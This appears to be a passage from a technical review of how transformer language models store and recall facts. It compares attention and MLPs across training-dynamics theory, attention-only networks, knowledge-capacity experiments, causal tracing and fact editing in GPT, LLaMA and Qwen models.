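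$$\frac1R\sqrt{\frac{1-1/R}{D}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1S\sqrt{\frac{1-1/D}{R}} .$$

This growth is exponential because a larger $W_{KQ}(z)$ speeds up the growth of $W_{OV}(a,z)$ and vice versa. A moderate difference in rate therefore soon becomes a large difference in size.

In the paper's experiment, $S = 16$, $R = 4$ and $D = 8$, so there are 32 attributes. The relation weights start out growing about 2.6 times as fast as the subject weights. At that ratio, when the relation weights have grown a thousandfold, the subject weights have grown only about fourteenfold. The loss starts at $\log 32 \approx 3.5$, which corresponds to guessing among all attributes. It then stays for a while at $\log 8 \approx 2.1$, where the model has narrowed the answer to the eight attributes of the right relation, before it falls to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for these values of $R$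 and $D$, so the plateau also appears well outside the range the proof covers. Nichani and colleagues saw a similar stage in a head with softmax and random embeddings.

They call this stage hallucination, because the model gives plausible but wrong answers. Asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of a random country. In the experiment, seven of eight sampled answers would be wrong.

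The theorem assumes one-hot embeddings, which don't interfere with one another, so it doesn't settle whether training can store facts as compactly as the constructions do. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyzes gradient descent in a harder setting, with overlapping embeddings, a limited number of training examples and an MLP.

The order of learning also depends on the optimizer. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies the same model but gives every pair of subject and relation its own attribute, so that $D = S$. Under gradient flow, the subject part of the prediction takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long as the relation part to reach a given accuracy, which matches the growth rates above. An idealized version of Muon, an optimizer that equalizes the strength of the different directions in each weight update, learns both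 parts in about the same time.

An idealized version of Adam moves every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. With this optimizer, whether the model learns the relation or the subject first depends on the embeddings. With one-hot vectors, the two take about equally long to learn. With certain other orthogonal vectors, either the relation or the subject comes first by a wide margin. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer model with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and it learned to name an attribute of the right type before it learned to name the right attribute. The theory for plain gradient descent fits this order but doesn't fully explain it.

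### Plateaus in larger models

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found similar stages in a more realistic setting. They trained an eight-layer transformer with MLPs and about 44 million non-embedding parameters on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and location in sentences built from templates. They tested the model on templates it had not seen for each person, so it could not succeed by memorizing sentences.

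The model quickly learned how common each attribute's values are. Its loss then stayed at the level of an ideal model with no information about individuals, which corresponds to the plateau at $\log D$. It began to learn facts about particular people only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues take this as support for a statistical explanation, in which the model must train on several biographies of the same person before it can connect the attributes with that person. However, the growth rates above predict the same proportionality without this requirement. Gradient flow uses all possible prompts at once, and the weights for a subject still grow at a rate proportional to $1/S$. A slow start in optimization would explain the result equally well, at least for plain gradient descent.

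Accuracy hardly changes during the plateau, but attention does. Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at different times in training, then trained new models with these patterns in place of their own. With patterns from after the plateau, the new models had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model. That early, the model attended mostly to the words that indicate the type of attribute and little to the person's name. The researchers suggest that errors in the answer then have little effect on the weights that process the name, so learning the relation first may delay learning the subject.

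The same stages appeared when a recurrent layer replaced attention, so the plateau is not specific to attention. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the training data more often than others. The model also learned more by the end when it trained on a subset of the people first and then on everyone, probably because the attention patterns it learned from the subset worked for the rest.

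Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" differently, to mean overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data. These begin when the plateau ends. During the plateau, the model spreads its probability over all plausible answers, so its answers are mostly wrong but not overconfident.

Fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what the model had learned about the original ones. The damage was probably in the MLP layers, because the model's attention patterns stayed stable and the researchers reproduced the effect in a small MLP without attention. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this damage. Vasudeva and colleagues did something closer to this when they fine-tuned on lists about known subjects.

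### When the training data allow other solutions

Weights that recall every fact in any context fit the training data perfectly, but other weights may fit just as well. In that case, the data can determine which weights training finds. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) tested this with small four-layer transformers. The data contained 100 facts, each a pair of tokens without a relation, and ten templates. Each template had two positions for the fact and a Markov chain that generated filler tokens.

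The researchers varied how many of the ten templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine. Each fact and each template appeared about equally often overall, so only the combinations changed. The networks always learned to recall the facts in the templates where they had seen them. In the other templates, recall failed badly if the positions differed between templates and each fact appeared in only one or two of them, and in most cases longer training did not fix this. If all templates had the same positions, showing each fact in so few templates did much less harm.

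High diversity slowed learning. After about 3,000 steps, intermediate diversity gave the best recall in new templates, but by 16,000 steps the networks with high diversity had overtaken those with low diversity. As in the biography experiments, the networks first learned a more general pattern, in this case where a fact belongs.

The networks had enough capacity at every level of diversity, and the weights that generalize always minimize the training loss. To find out what went wrong, Behnia and colleagues took parts from a network trained on diverse data, froze them, and trained the rest on low-diversity data. Taking only the tokens' output vectors or only their input embeddings did not improve recall in new templates, but taking both did.

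They also took everything except the output vectors from the well-trained network and trained new output vectors on low-diversity data. This worked perfectly while the other weights stayed frozen, but performance fell when they trained those weights too. So low diversity can prevent training from finding good weights, and can also move a network away from good weights it already has.

### Comparing trained heads with the construction

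Vasudeva and colleagues trained their one-layer, attention-only model on records that each contained random filler, which made the data very diverse. After pretraining on 256 subjects, one of the model's three heads attended to the most recent relation token and another to the most recent copy of the subject. The constructed subject head attends equally to all copies of the subject but produces the same output.

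The researchers then compared each head's output with the output predicted by Proposition 1, their construction for factual recall. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones. Both heads closely matched their predicted outputs.

This is good evidence for the relation head. If it had listed the attributes of the wrong relation, the similarity would have been zero. The measure is much less informative for the subject head, whose predicted output lowers the 248 attributes that the subject lacks and leaves the other eight unchanged. A head that lowered all 256 attributes equally, whatever the subject, would contain no facts, but its output would still have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the prediction. The interpretation is still probably right, because the model recalls the facts correctly and this is the head that reads the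 subject.

The measure can also give a low score to a head that works equally well. With a different random seed, the subject head can instead raise the subject's own attributes, much as in the construction of Nichani and colleagues. The cosine similarity between the outputs of the two constructed subject heads is zero, because each output is nonzero only where the other is zero. Subtracting each output's average over all attributes first would fix both problems. The two correct versions would then match perfectly, and the head without facts would have an output of zero.

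The match became much weaker when Vasudeva and colleagues increased the number of subjects from 256 to 2,048. The outputs of the subject and relation heads had low similarity to the predicted ones, although factual recall was still perfect. The researchers also raised the head dimension from 256 to 2,048, so the number of subjects may not be the only cause. The construction doesn't need this increase, because its OV matrices for these two heads have rank at most 256, the number of attributes.

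Low similarity might only mean that the heads divide the scores differently, as with the other seed. But the two models also behaved differently after fine-tuning on lists about 32 subjects. For subjects outside those lists, the model pretrained on 2,048 subjects often failed to name any attribute of the right subject, while the model pretrained on 256 subjects could usually still name one.

This makes it risky to extrapolate from small models. The proof holds for any number of subjects, so it gives no reason to expect a change between 256 and 2,048, and accuracy in pretraining didn't reveal one. Language models store facts about far more than 2,048 subjects. Applying the construction to them would require evidence that the match holds, or at least levels off, over a range of sizes.

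### Different weights for the same facts

A small example from Wong shows how loosely the facts constrain the weights. It uses the people from Wong's fact table. Astrid and Bernard were born in Singapore and Colin in Malaysia, while Astrid and Colin live in Malaysia and Bernard in Singapore. One head attends equally to the person and the relation, and its OV matrix contains these scores:

| Token | Malaysia | Singapore |
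|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

The head averages the person's row and the relation's row. This gives all six correct answers, but the matrix does not resemble the fact table. Astrid's row is empty, so her answers come entirely from the relation's row. The row for "born in" favors Singapore, although Colin was born in Malaysia, and the larger number in Colin's row corrects this.

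Other matrices produce the same scores. For example, adding 10 to Singapore's entry in each person's row and subtracting 10 from its entry in both relation rows leaves every average the same, but "born in" now lowers Singapore's score by 8 before averaging. Wong notes that if a layer's rank is higher than the table's, there are infinitely many ways to encode the same facts. Many of them are probably hard to interpret, with the answers for one relation spread over several heads.

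Neither correct answers nor identical scores on every prompt can therefore show that a network uses a particular construction. Which construction it uses can still matter when the prompts change. The added and subtracted 10 cancel only if the prompt contains both a person and a relation. In a list of example pairs without a relation token, nothing would cancel the extra score for Singapore, so two models with the same factual recall could start fine-tuning on such lists with very different scores. This might partly explain why the models with 256 and 2,048 subjects behaved differently, although nobody has tested it.

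### Weights learned from natural text

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, start from ordinary text instead of an artificial task. They derive formulas for the weights that an attention-only transformer learns early in training. The model has one-hot embeddings, but it keeps the residual connections and can have several layers. After $s$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, from a very small random start, the output matrix and the value matrix of every layer are approximately

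$$W_{\text{out}} \approx s\eta\,B \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_V \approx \frac{s(s-1)}{2}\,\eta^2\,\Phi^\top B^\top .$$

$B$ measures how often one word directly follows another, and $\Phi$ measures how often one word appears anywhere before another, both compared with a baseline. The KQ matrix combines these statistics in a more complicated way and grows with $\eta^4$, so it starts to develop last. This resembles the fine-tuning of the relation head, where the KQ matrix got no useful gradient until the OV matrix had changed.

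Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using a 3,000-word vocabulary. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At a rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

The theorem guarantees much less than this. For a model of this size, it covers only the first five steps at the lower rate and not even one step at the higher rate. But the model had not learned much either. At the higher rate, its loss fell from 8.00, equivalent to guessing among 3,000 equally likely words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210.

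They also examined Pythia-1.4B, a pretrained language model with MLPs. Its weights cannot be compared directly with the formulas, so they compared which tokens its attention weights and layer outputs associate with one another. The agreement was strong early in training in almost all layers, then declined, starting with the earlier layers. Leaving out the MLP's contribution to a layer's output made little difference except in the first layer. The comparison ends at step 512 of a 143,000-step training run.

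The associations are between words such as "fish" and "pond", or "red" and "truck". Applied to facts, the same statistics would connect "Parthenon" with both "Greece" and "marble", and "country" with the names of countries. Subject heads and relation heads make roughly these two kinds of connection, so early training on natural text may well begin to build an additive scheme. But Im and colleagues did not test factual recall. Their formulas describe the beginning of training, and in the biography experiments the model learned facts about individuals only after it had learned the general statistics.

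## Networks whose MLPs are imitated, removed or frozen

An attention-only network might recall facts less well than a standard transformer because attention can't compute what an MLP computes, or because it needs more parameters or more training to compute the same thing. Huben and Morris (2023) prove in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that attention heads can copy an MLP one neuron at a time, which largely rules out the first explanation for deep networks.

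### One head per neuron

The proof uses the activation function SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,s(z)$, where $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. A neuron with input weights $w$ and output vector $v$ therefore adds $(w\cdot x)\,s(w\cdot x)\,v$ to the vector $x$ at each position.

Softmax can supply the sigmoid. If a head chooses between two tokens with scores 0 and $-z$, their attention weights are exactly $s(z)$ and $s(-z)$. Huben and Morris add an extra "bias" token to the prompt and let every token attend only to itself and to this one. The token's score for itself is 0 and its score for the bias token is $-w\cdot x$. The OV matrix maps $x$ to $(w\cdot x)\,v$ and the bias token to zero, so the head outputs

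$$s(w\cdot x)\,(w\cdot x)\,v + s(-w\cdot x)\cdot 0 = \text{SiLU}(w\cdot x)\,v .$$

Both of the head's matrices have rank 1, so a head dimension of 1 is enough. An MLP of width $m$ becomes $m$ such heads. The copy is exact for SiLU and approximate for other common activation functions. For example, $\text{SiLU}(kz)/k$ differs from $\text{ReLU}(z)$ by at most $0.28/k$.

For example, these heads can replace the four neurons that store the swapped cities of Jack and Alice. With $k = 10$, the head that imitates the neuron for Jack and "born in" outputs 0.99995 if both tokens are present and 0 if only one is. An earlier attention layer still has to copy both tokens into one vector, so the heads that replace the MLP form a second attention layer.

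The unusual mask is a bigger departure from real models than the bias token, because an ordinary language model lets each token attend to everything before it. Huben and Morris show how to imitate their mask with ordinary attention by giving each position its own extra dimension and adding a large number to the scores of the permitted tokens. They calculate that 1.6 billion is large enough for GPT-2, although their own bounds on the weights give about 13 billion. They expect numbers this large to interfere with training. The proof also assumes that normalization doesn't change the extra coordinate used for the bias token, but standard layer normalization does change it. The proof doesn't cover the gated MLPs in most recent models.

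The main drawback of the conversion is the number of heads it needs. A layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads and an MLP of width 49,152, so the conversion would add 49,152 heads per layer. The number of stored parameters needn't grow, because all the new heads can share one key vector and each can use $w$ as both its query and its value vector, leaving only $w$ and $v$ to store, as in the original neuron. But the computation is wasteful, since each head would calculate attention scores for every pair of tokens and discard almost all of them. Leaving out the MLP therefore affects a deep network's efficiency more than what it can express in principle.

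The construction doesn't show that training would find such heads. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) had already avoided this problem by replacing the MLP with trained vectors, which every head can attend to along with the tokens in the prompt. With as many of these vectors as the MLP had neurons, the layer has as many parameters as before, and the vectors serve as a store the same size as the MLP.

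### Language models trained without MLPs

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, derive an attention-only architecture from a simple model of token vectors. In this model, each vector is a point in one of several low-dimensional subspaces, plus some noise from the others. Each attention layer performs one step of a denoising algorithm, and stacking the layers "unrolls" the algorithm. They prove that, if the subspaces are orthogonal and known, every layer increases the signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor. In practice, the network has to learn its matrices.

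They trained several networks on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The most informative one uses ordinary attention and is about the size of the smallest GPT-2:

| | Attention only | GPT-2 Base |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 122 million | 124 million |
| Layers | 24 | 12 |
| Embedding dimension | 896 | 768 |
| Loss on LAMBADA | 4.42 | 4.32 |
| Loss on Penn Treebank | 5.52 | 5.75 |
| Loss on WikiText | 4.19 | 4.13 |
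| Accuracy on LAMBADA | 38% | 40% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 86% | 87% |
| Children's Book Test, named entities | 82% | 84% |

The results are close, though GPT-2 did slightly better on everything except Penn Treebank. A variant that uses a single matrix for queries, keys and values did worse, scoring 29% on LAMBADA even with 182 million parameters.

Wang and colleagues describe the network in the table as identical to GPT-2 except for the missing MLPs, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) repeats this. But the network is also wider than GPT-2 and has twice as many layers. At $4d^2$ parameters per attention layer, it has about 77 million attention parameters, compared with about 28 million in GPT-2. The experiment shows that a network can replace its MLPs with much more attention with little loss in performance, but not that the MLPs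 in a given network contribute little.

The evaluation also doesn't test knowledge. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and in the Children's Book Test it chooses which of ten words is missing from a sentence in a story. Both mainly test the use of context, so a network could do well on them and still know few facts.

Ndubuaku and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using networks of 6 to 87 million parameters and up to 105 billion tokens of training text. At the same depth, the attention-only network's loss was 0.47 nats higher than the standard transformer's, so its perplexity was about 1.6 times as high. With equal training computation, the gap was 0.26 nats, or a factor of about 1.3 in perplexity. Attention-only networks were better at answering from information in the prompt and worse at answering from knowledge stored in their weights.

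The attention-only networks in these two comparisons had fewer parameters, so the results don't necessarily show that attention is bad at storing facts. When networks are matched for computation, the attention-only one has fewer parameters because comparing every pair of tokens takes computation but uses no parameters. We would expect a smaller network to store fewer facts, wherever in the network it stored them.

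Ndubuaku and colleagues also tracked how the weight matrices changed during training. The key and query matrices took shape in the first quarter, while the matrices that carry content kept gaining rank for much longer. Without MLPs, this later growth in rank moved to attention's output matrices. The constructions for factual recall also store facts there, in the OV matrices. But a higher rank only shows that a matrix has become more complex, so this is indirect support at best.

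### Counting the facts

A more direct test of storage is to train networks on invented facts and measure how much they learn per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with biographies in the 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models* on knowledge capacity, testing standard networks and networks with smaller MLPs or none.

The number of bits learned is calculated from the loss on names and attributes, so partial knowledge counts too. One person's attributes amount to 47.6 bits, including 8.2 bits for a university chosen from 300. With a million people, each name adds about 7.3 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a network would need about 27 million parameters to store all the names and attributes.

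"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3" reports that networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times in training. Removing every MLP from a GPT-2-type network did not lower this figure. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the standard networks stored about 1 bit per parameter, and the networks without MLPs stored less than two-thirds as much. Shrinking the MLPs, apparently to a quarter of their usual size, made little difference in either case.

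The result for 1,000 appearances is the best evidence that attention can store facts as compactly as an MLP. It also goes beyond the constructions, because the names and most attributes in these biographies consist of several tokens. Several attention layers can evidently handle this, although a single layer can't. The experiment doesn't show how the layers do it, or whether they add up separate contributions for the subject and the relation.

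The ratio is per parameter, however, so it doesn't mean that removing a network's MLPs would leave its stored facts intact. Without the MLP, a standard block has a third of its original parameters. Storing as much would take about three times as many blocks of the same width, ignoring the embeddings.

The result for 100 appearances reflects ease of training, because the longer runs show that the capacity exists. It may also be more relevant to real language models than the longer runs, since ordinary text mentions many facts only rarely. The MLP made facts easier to learn in this task, whereas it seemed to be the part that was hard to train in the equal-size comparison by Dana and colleagues, which used a less realistic task. The type of MLP also matters. In the 100-appearance setting, Allen-Zhu and Li found that LLaMA-type networks could store 1.3 times less per parameter than GPT-2-type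 ones, and they traced most of the difference to the gated MLP.

### Freezing one part of the network

Another approach keeps every component but trains only some of them. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze parts of Llama-type transformers at their random starting values. They froze the MLPs in one version and the key and query matrices in another. In a third, they replaced the attention pattern with a fixed random one that doesn't depend on the text.

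To test storage, they trained each version on 262,144 random pairs of a key and a value, with 512 possible values, so each pair is worth 9 bits. In a separate test, the prompt listed up to 30 pairs and then asked for the value of one of the keys:

| Version | Trainable parameters in the storage test | Pairs memorized | Bits per trainable parameter | Accuracy when the pairs are in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
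| Everything trained | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| MLPs frozen | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| Keys and queries frozen | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| Fixed random attention | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

(The paper's text swaps 1.13 and 2.25, but only the order in the table fits the accuracies.)

Freezing the MLPs did by far the most damage to storage and none to finding a value in the prompt. Fixed random attention had nearly the opposite effect. This supports the usual view that MLPs memorize and attention retrieves, provided "retrieves" means copying from the prompt, as induction heads do. Retrieving a fact from the weights, which the storage test measures, depends on both parts.

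Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLPs work together to memorize, and their results support this more strongly than is apparent from the table. Freezing the keys and queries removed only about 66,000 trainable parameters, yet the network lost 31% of the pairs, or about 730,000 bits. That is 11 bits per frozen parameter, several times more than any version of the network stored per parameter. The key and query matrices can hardly have held all that information, so training them probably let the rest of the network store more. When the MLPs were frozen, the loss was about 4.8 bits per frozen parameter, and that information may not all have been stored in the MLPs either.

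Unlike a missing MLP, a frozen one still applies a random transformation to every vector, and the trained parts have to work around it. This may be one reason the version with frozen MLPs stored only 1.13 bits per parameter, while networks without MLPs stored about 2 in the biography experiments. The tasks and the amount of training also differed.

Freezing the keys and queries did little harm to ordinary language modeling. On educational web text, the loss rose from 3.05 to 3.16, compared with 4.08 for fixed random attention. A head with random keys and queries can still learn where to attend, because the network can adjust the vectors that the head compares. So a deeper network can control attention without good KQ matrices like those in the constructions.

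### Which layer learns an association first

Even if attention and the MLP can both store an association, training may favor one of them. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) studies this with a task in which two answers compete. A trigger token appears several times in a sequence of 256 tokens. Half the time, the next token is a target that the model has to infer from the sequence, and otherwise it is a generic token that is the same in every sequence, much as "the" often follows "in". The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token.

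A trained two-layer transformer gave the generic token a probability of about one half, the correct value. When Chen and colleagues removed the second layer's MLP, the model gave the target a probability of about 98%. The second attention layer had learned to attend to the targets and ignore the generic tokens, and the MLP had learned to produce the generic token after the trigger.

Their explanation comes from analyzing the first training step of a simplified network with one attention layer and a linear layer in place of the MLP. After that step, the linear layer favors the generic token by an amount that doesn't depend on the vocabulary size $N$. The corresponding signal in attention's value matrix is about $N$ times weaker, because the head initially averages over the whole sequence. Attention therefore needs on the order of $N$ training sequences to learn the association reliably, while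 the linear layer needs only a few and so learns it first.

This result concerns ease of training, and attention can also store the same association when there are no MLPs. In networks without them, Chen and colleagues found that the value matrix stored both kinds of information. It stored the generic token in a single direction, the one with the smallest nonzero singular value, and deleting that direction left clean predictions when the generic token was not too common. Their proof covers a small case with two possible targets.

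They also tested Pythia-1B on a factual prompt. After "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 50% and "Spain" 8%. They then kept only the strongest components of some of the MLP weights, a technique called LASER. This lowered the probability of "the" to 3% and raised that of "Spain" to 30%.

The fact may still be stored in the MLPs, because the strongest components of the changed weights remained, as did the other MLPs. The word "the" isn't a failure of recall, since the unmodified model went on to write that Madrid is in the north of Spain. The unmodified model also answers "Spain" if the prompt ends with "in the country of". The experiment shows that parts of the MLPs favor the generic continuation "the" over "Spain" when both are reasonable.

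### Bypassing attention

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, intervened on attention instead. They bypassed attention in one layer at a time in six pretrained GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. In the bypassed layer, every token attends only to itself, so no information moves between positions. The value and output matrices and the MLP are unchanged.

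They measured verbatim memorization on about 15,000 training passages per model family that the models could reproduce. The GPT-Neo models received 150 tokens and had to produce the next 50, while the Pythia models received 32 and had to produce the next 32. Bypassing attention in an early layer made the models incoherent. Bypassing it in the last quarter of the layers substantially reduced verbatim copying but hardly affected scores on standard benchmarks. The effect was smaller in larger models.

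Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the later layers is primarily responsible for memorization. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't test bypassing the MLPs. Bypassing a layer also has the same weakness as deleting one. Even if the MLPs stored the whole text of a passage, the model would still need attention to keep track of which passage it was reciting and how far it had got.

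Exact reproduction is also much easier to disrupt than recall of a fact. If the bypass lowered the chance of getting each token right from 100% to 98%, the model would complete a 50-token passage correctly only 36% of the time, but it would still get a one-token answer right 98% of the time. Bypassing many of the later layers hardly changed scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that depend partly on factual knowledge. Those layers may therefore matter much more for reciting a text word for word than for knowing its content.

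## Where pretrained language models keep facts, and which predictions hold

Researchers have mostly looked for facts in the MLPs of pretrained language models. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Mor Geva and colleagues, pointed out that an MLP has almost the same formula as a key-value memory. Each neuron has an input vector, the key, which determines how strongly the neuron responds, and an output vector, the value, which the neuron adds to the MLP's output. The paper conjectured that each key matches a pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents the tokens that usually follow it. Researchers still describe MLPs this way, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

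### Tracing facts to the MLPs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find out which parts of a network matter for recalling a fact. The method compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its internal vectors.
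- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one of the recorded clean vectors back in its place.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. *Representation Shattering in Transformers*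 (2024) applied causal tracing to a two-layer toy transformer and likewise found a higher score for the first MLP than for the second.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the Space Needle while the model processes its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues described the stages in more detail in 2023, as summarized by Chughtai and colleagues. First, the MLPs add many attributes to the subject's vector, a stage that a one-layer model lacks. Information about the relation then moves to the last token, and attention heads in later layers extract the attribute that fits the relation.

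The tracing result alone doesn't rule out that attention stores facts. In the one-layer construction, the subject head attends from the last position to "Parthenon", so a trace would show that attention matters at the last token. GPT-2 XL showed this too, and Meng and colleagues interpreted it as copying. But the trace would look the same whether the OV matrix copied a fact or supplied it.

Their second test is more informative. They restored a clean vector at the subject in an early layer but held the later MLPs at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run, which they call severing the MLPs. The early vector then lost its effect. Severing attention instead caused no such change. If heads at the end of the prompt could look up "Seattle" from the bare name, a clean name should have been enough, so GPT-2 XL seems to need the MLPs at the subject. The test may exaggerate how much it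 needs them, because a severed MLP still adds its output for a garbled name, which could push the model towards wrong answers.

Meng and colleagues also edited facts, treating the second matrix $W$ of an MLP as a linear associative memory. To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method, ROME, computes the vector $k$ that the subject produces inside the MLP and finds an output $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

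$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k},$$

where $C$ measures how the inner vectors of the MLP overlap on ordinary text. This adds one outer product to the matrix, much like a single term of the constructed memories, and the factor $C^{-1}$ reduces the effect on other facts. On a standard editing benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

This causal experiment shows that an MLP can hold a fact that the rest of the network uses. It is weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored, because a strong new association could override one stored elsewhere. Chughtai and colleagues cite later work by Hase and colleagues, which found that successfully editing a fact in a layer may not reliably show that the fact was stored there.

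### A different pattern in Qwen

These results came from GPT-type models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Five were GPT models, four were LLaMA-based and eight were based on Qwen 2.5. DeepSeek had further trained some of the LLaMA-based and Qwen-based models on the outputs of its own model R1. The study used only 100 prompts, which asked for facts that the models knew.

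Choe and colleagues restored and severed attention and MLPs at the last subject token, much as Meng and colleagues had done. They then added a knockout test, adapted from the 2023 paper by Geva and colleagues. This test uses an ordinary prompt without noise and sets to zero whatever either attention or the MLPs would add at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. If the model's output gets much worse, the deleted contributions mattered.

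The paper gives full results for four models:

| Model | Strongest early effect when restored | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing MLPs | Most damaging early knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLPs | 31% | 70% | MLPs |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLPs | 11% | 89% | MLPs |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | attention | 8% | 84% | attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | attention | 0% | 84% | attention |

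For GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, all three tests suggest that facts are stored in early MLPs. For the two Qwen-based models, restoration and knockout suggest early attention, but severing suggests the MLPs. Choe and colleagues trust the knockout test more. They argue that severing underestimates attention's role because information can flow around a severed attention layer by other paths. They conclude that Qwen-based models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers.

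The results also fit another explanation, in which Qwen keeps its facts in the MLPs and early attention might carry the subject's identity rather than facts about it. Restoring a clean attention output would then give the later MLPs a clean copy of the name, which is enough for the lookup. Severing attention would do little because the restored vector already contains the name, while severing the MLPs would prevent the lookup. Knocking out early attention would do damage because the model could no longer combine the pieces of a long name.

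Choe and colleagues tested part of this by rewriting their prompts so that every subject was a single token. In the restoration test, the Qwen-based models still relied more on early attention than the GPT-type models did, so joining the pieces of a name can't be the whole explanation. But a head can also copy a single token into a form that later MLPs can use more easily. The paper also reports only the restoration test for these prompts. A better test would be to edit the OV matrices of the early heads and check whether the models' recall of specific facts changes.

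The knockout score is also only loosely related to recall. Choe and colleagues counted how many of the model's 50 most likely output tokens were similar in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This measures whether the output still relates to the Space Needle, but not whether the model can still recall that it is in Seattle.

Some models were exceptions within their families. In GPT-2 Large, early attention also had a strong effect in the restoration test. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, knocking out early attention did clear damage, although the restoration test had shown no clear role for it. The seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. With 100 prompts, these exceptions are hard to interpret, but the gap between 8% and 84% in the table is too large to be sampling error.

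The cause of the difference between families is unknown. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these factors explained it. DeepSeek's models mostly behaved like the models they started from, so the pattern probably comes from the original pretraining.

### Whether contributions add up

The additive construction predicts separate subject and relation heads. Chughtai and colleagues found such heads in Pythia-2.8b and similar ones in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b.

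The main method, direct logit attribution, extends the score formula for one attention layer to a deep network. Ignoring normalization, one can calculate how much each head contributes to the score of "Italy" and divide that contribution among the tokens the head attends to.

They applied it to 106 hand-written prompts covering ten relations. The model's other high-scoring tokens fit an additive scheme. For the country of the Colosseum, "Italy" ranked first, followed by "Albania", which is a country but the wrong one, and "Rome", which is associated with the Colosseum but isn't a country. The pattern isn't always this clear. For the capital of England, the highest-ranked of the other capitals they checked was only 36th.

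Direct logit attribution measures each head's direct contribution to the logits, but not what would happen if the head were removed, since later layers might compensate. Chughtai and colleagues ran one causal test using activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from another run. Patching the top relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which indicates that these heads don't depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggested that this is less true in larger models. The paper does not measure how important each mechanism is.

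Pythia's MLPs share the relation heads' job, and they too raise the attributes of a relation by about the same amounts whatever the subject.

Depth makes the mechanism less purely additive, because the representations of the relation's words may already contain information about the subject when a mixed head attends to them. An additive model must get at least one question wrong about Jack and Alice, whose birthplaces and workplaces are swapped. The 106 prompts can't be used to measure how much a model needs the extra information, because they appear to include no such case: no two of the ten relations seem to have the same type of answer for the same subject.

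Agarwal's later experiment, which swapped hidden states, tests part of this account more causally. It supports the idea that models process the relation and the subject separately, but it doesn't show that the two contributions are added together.

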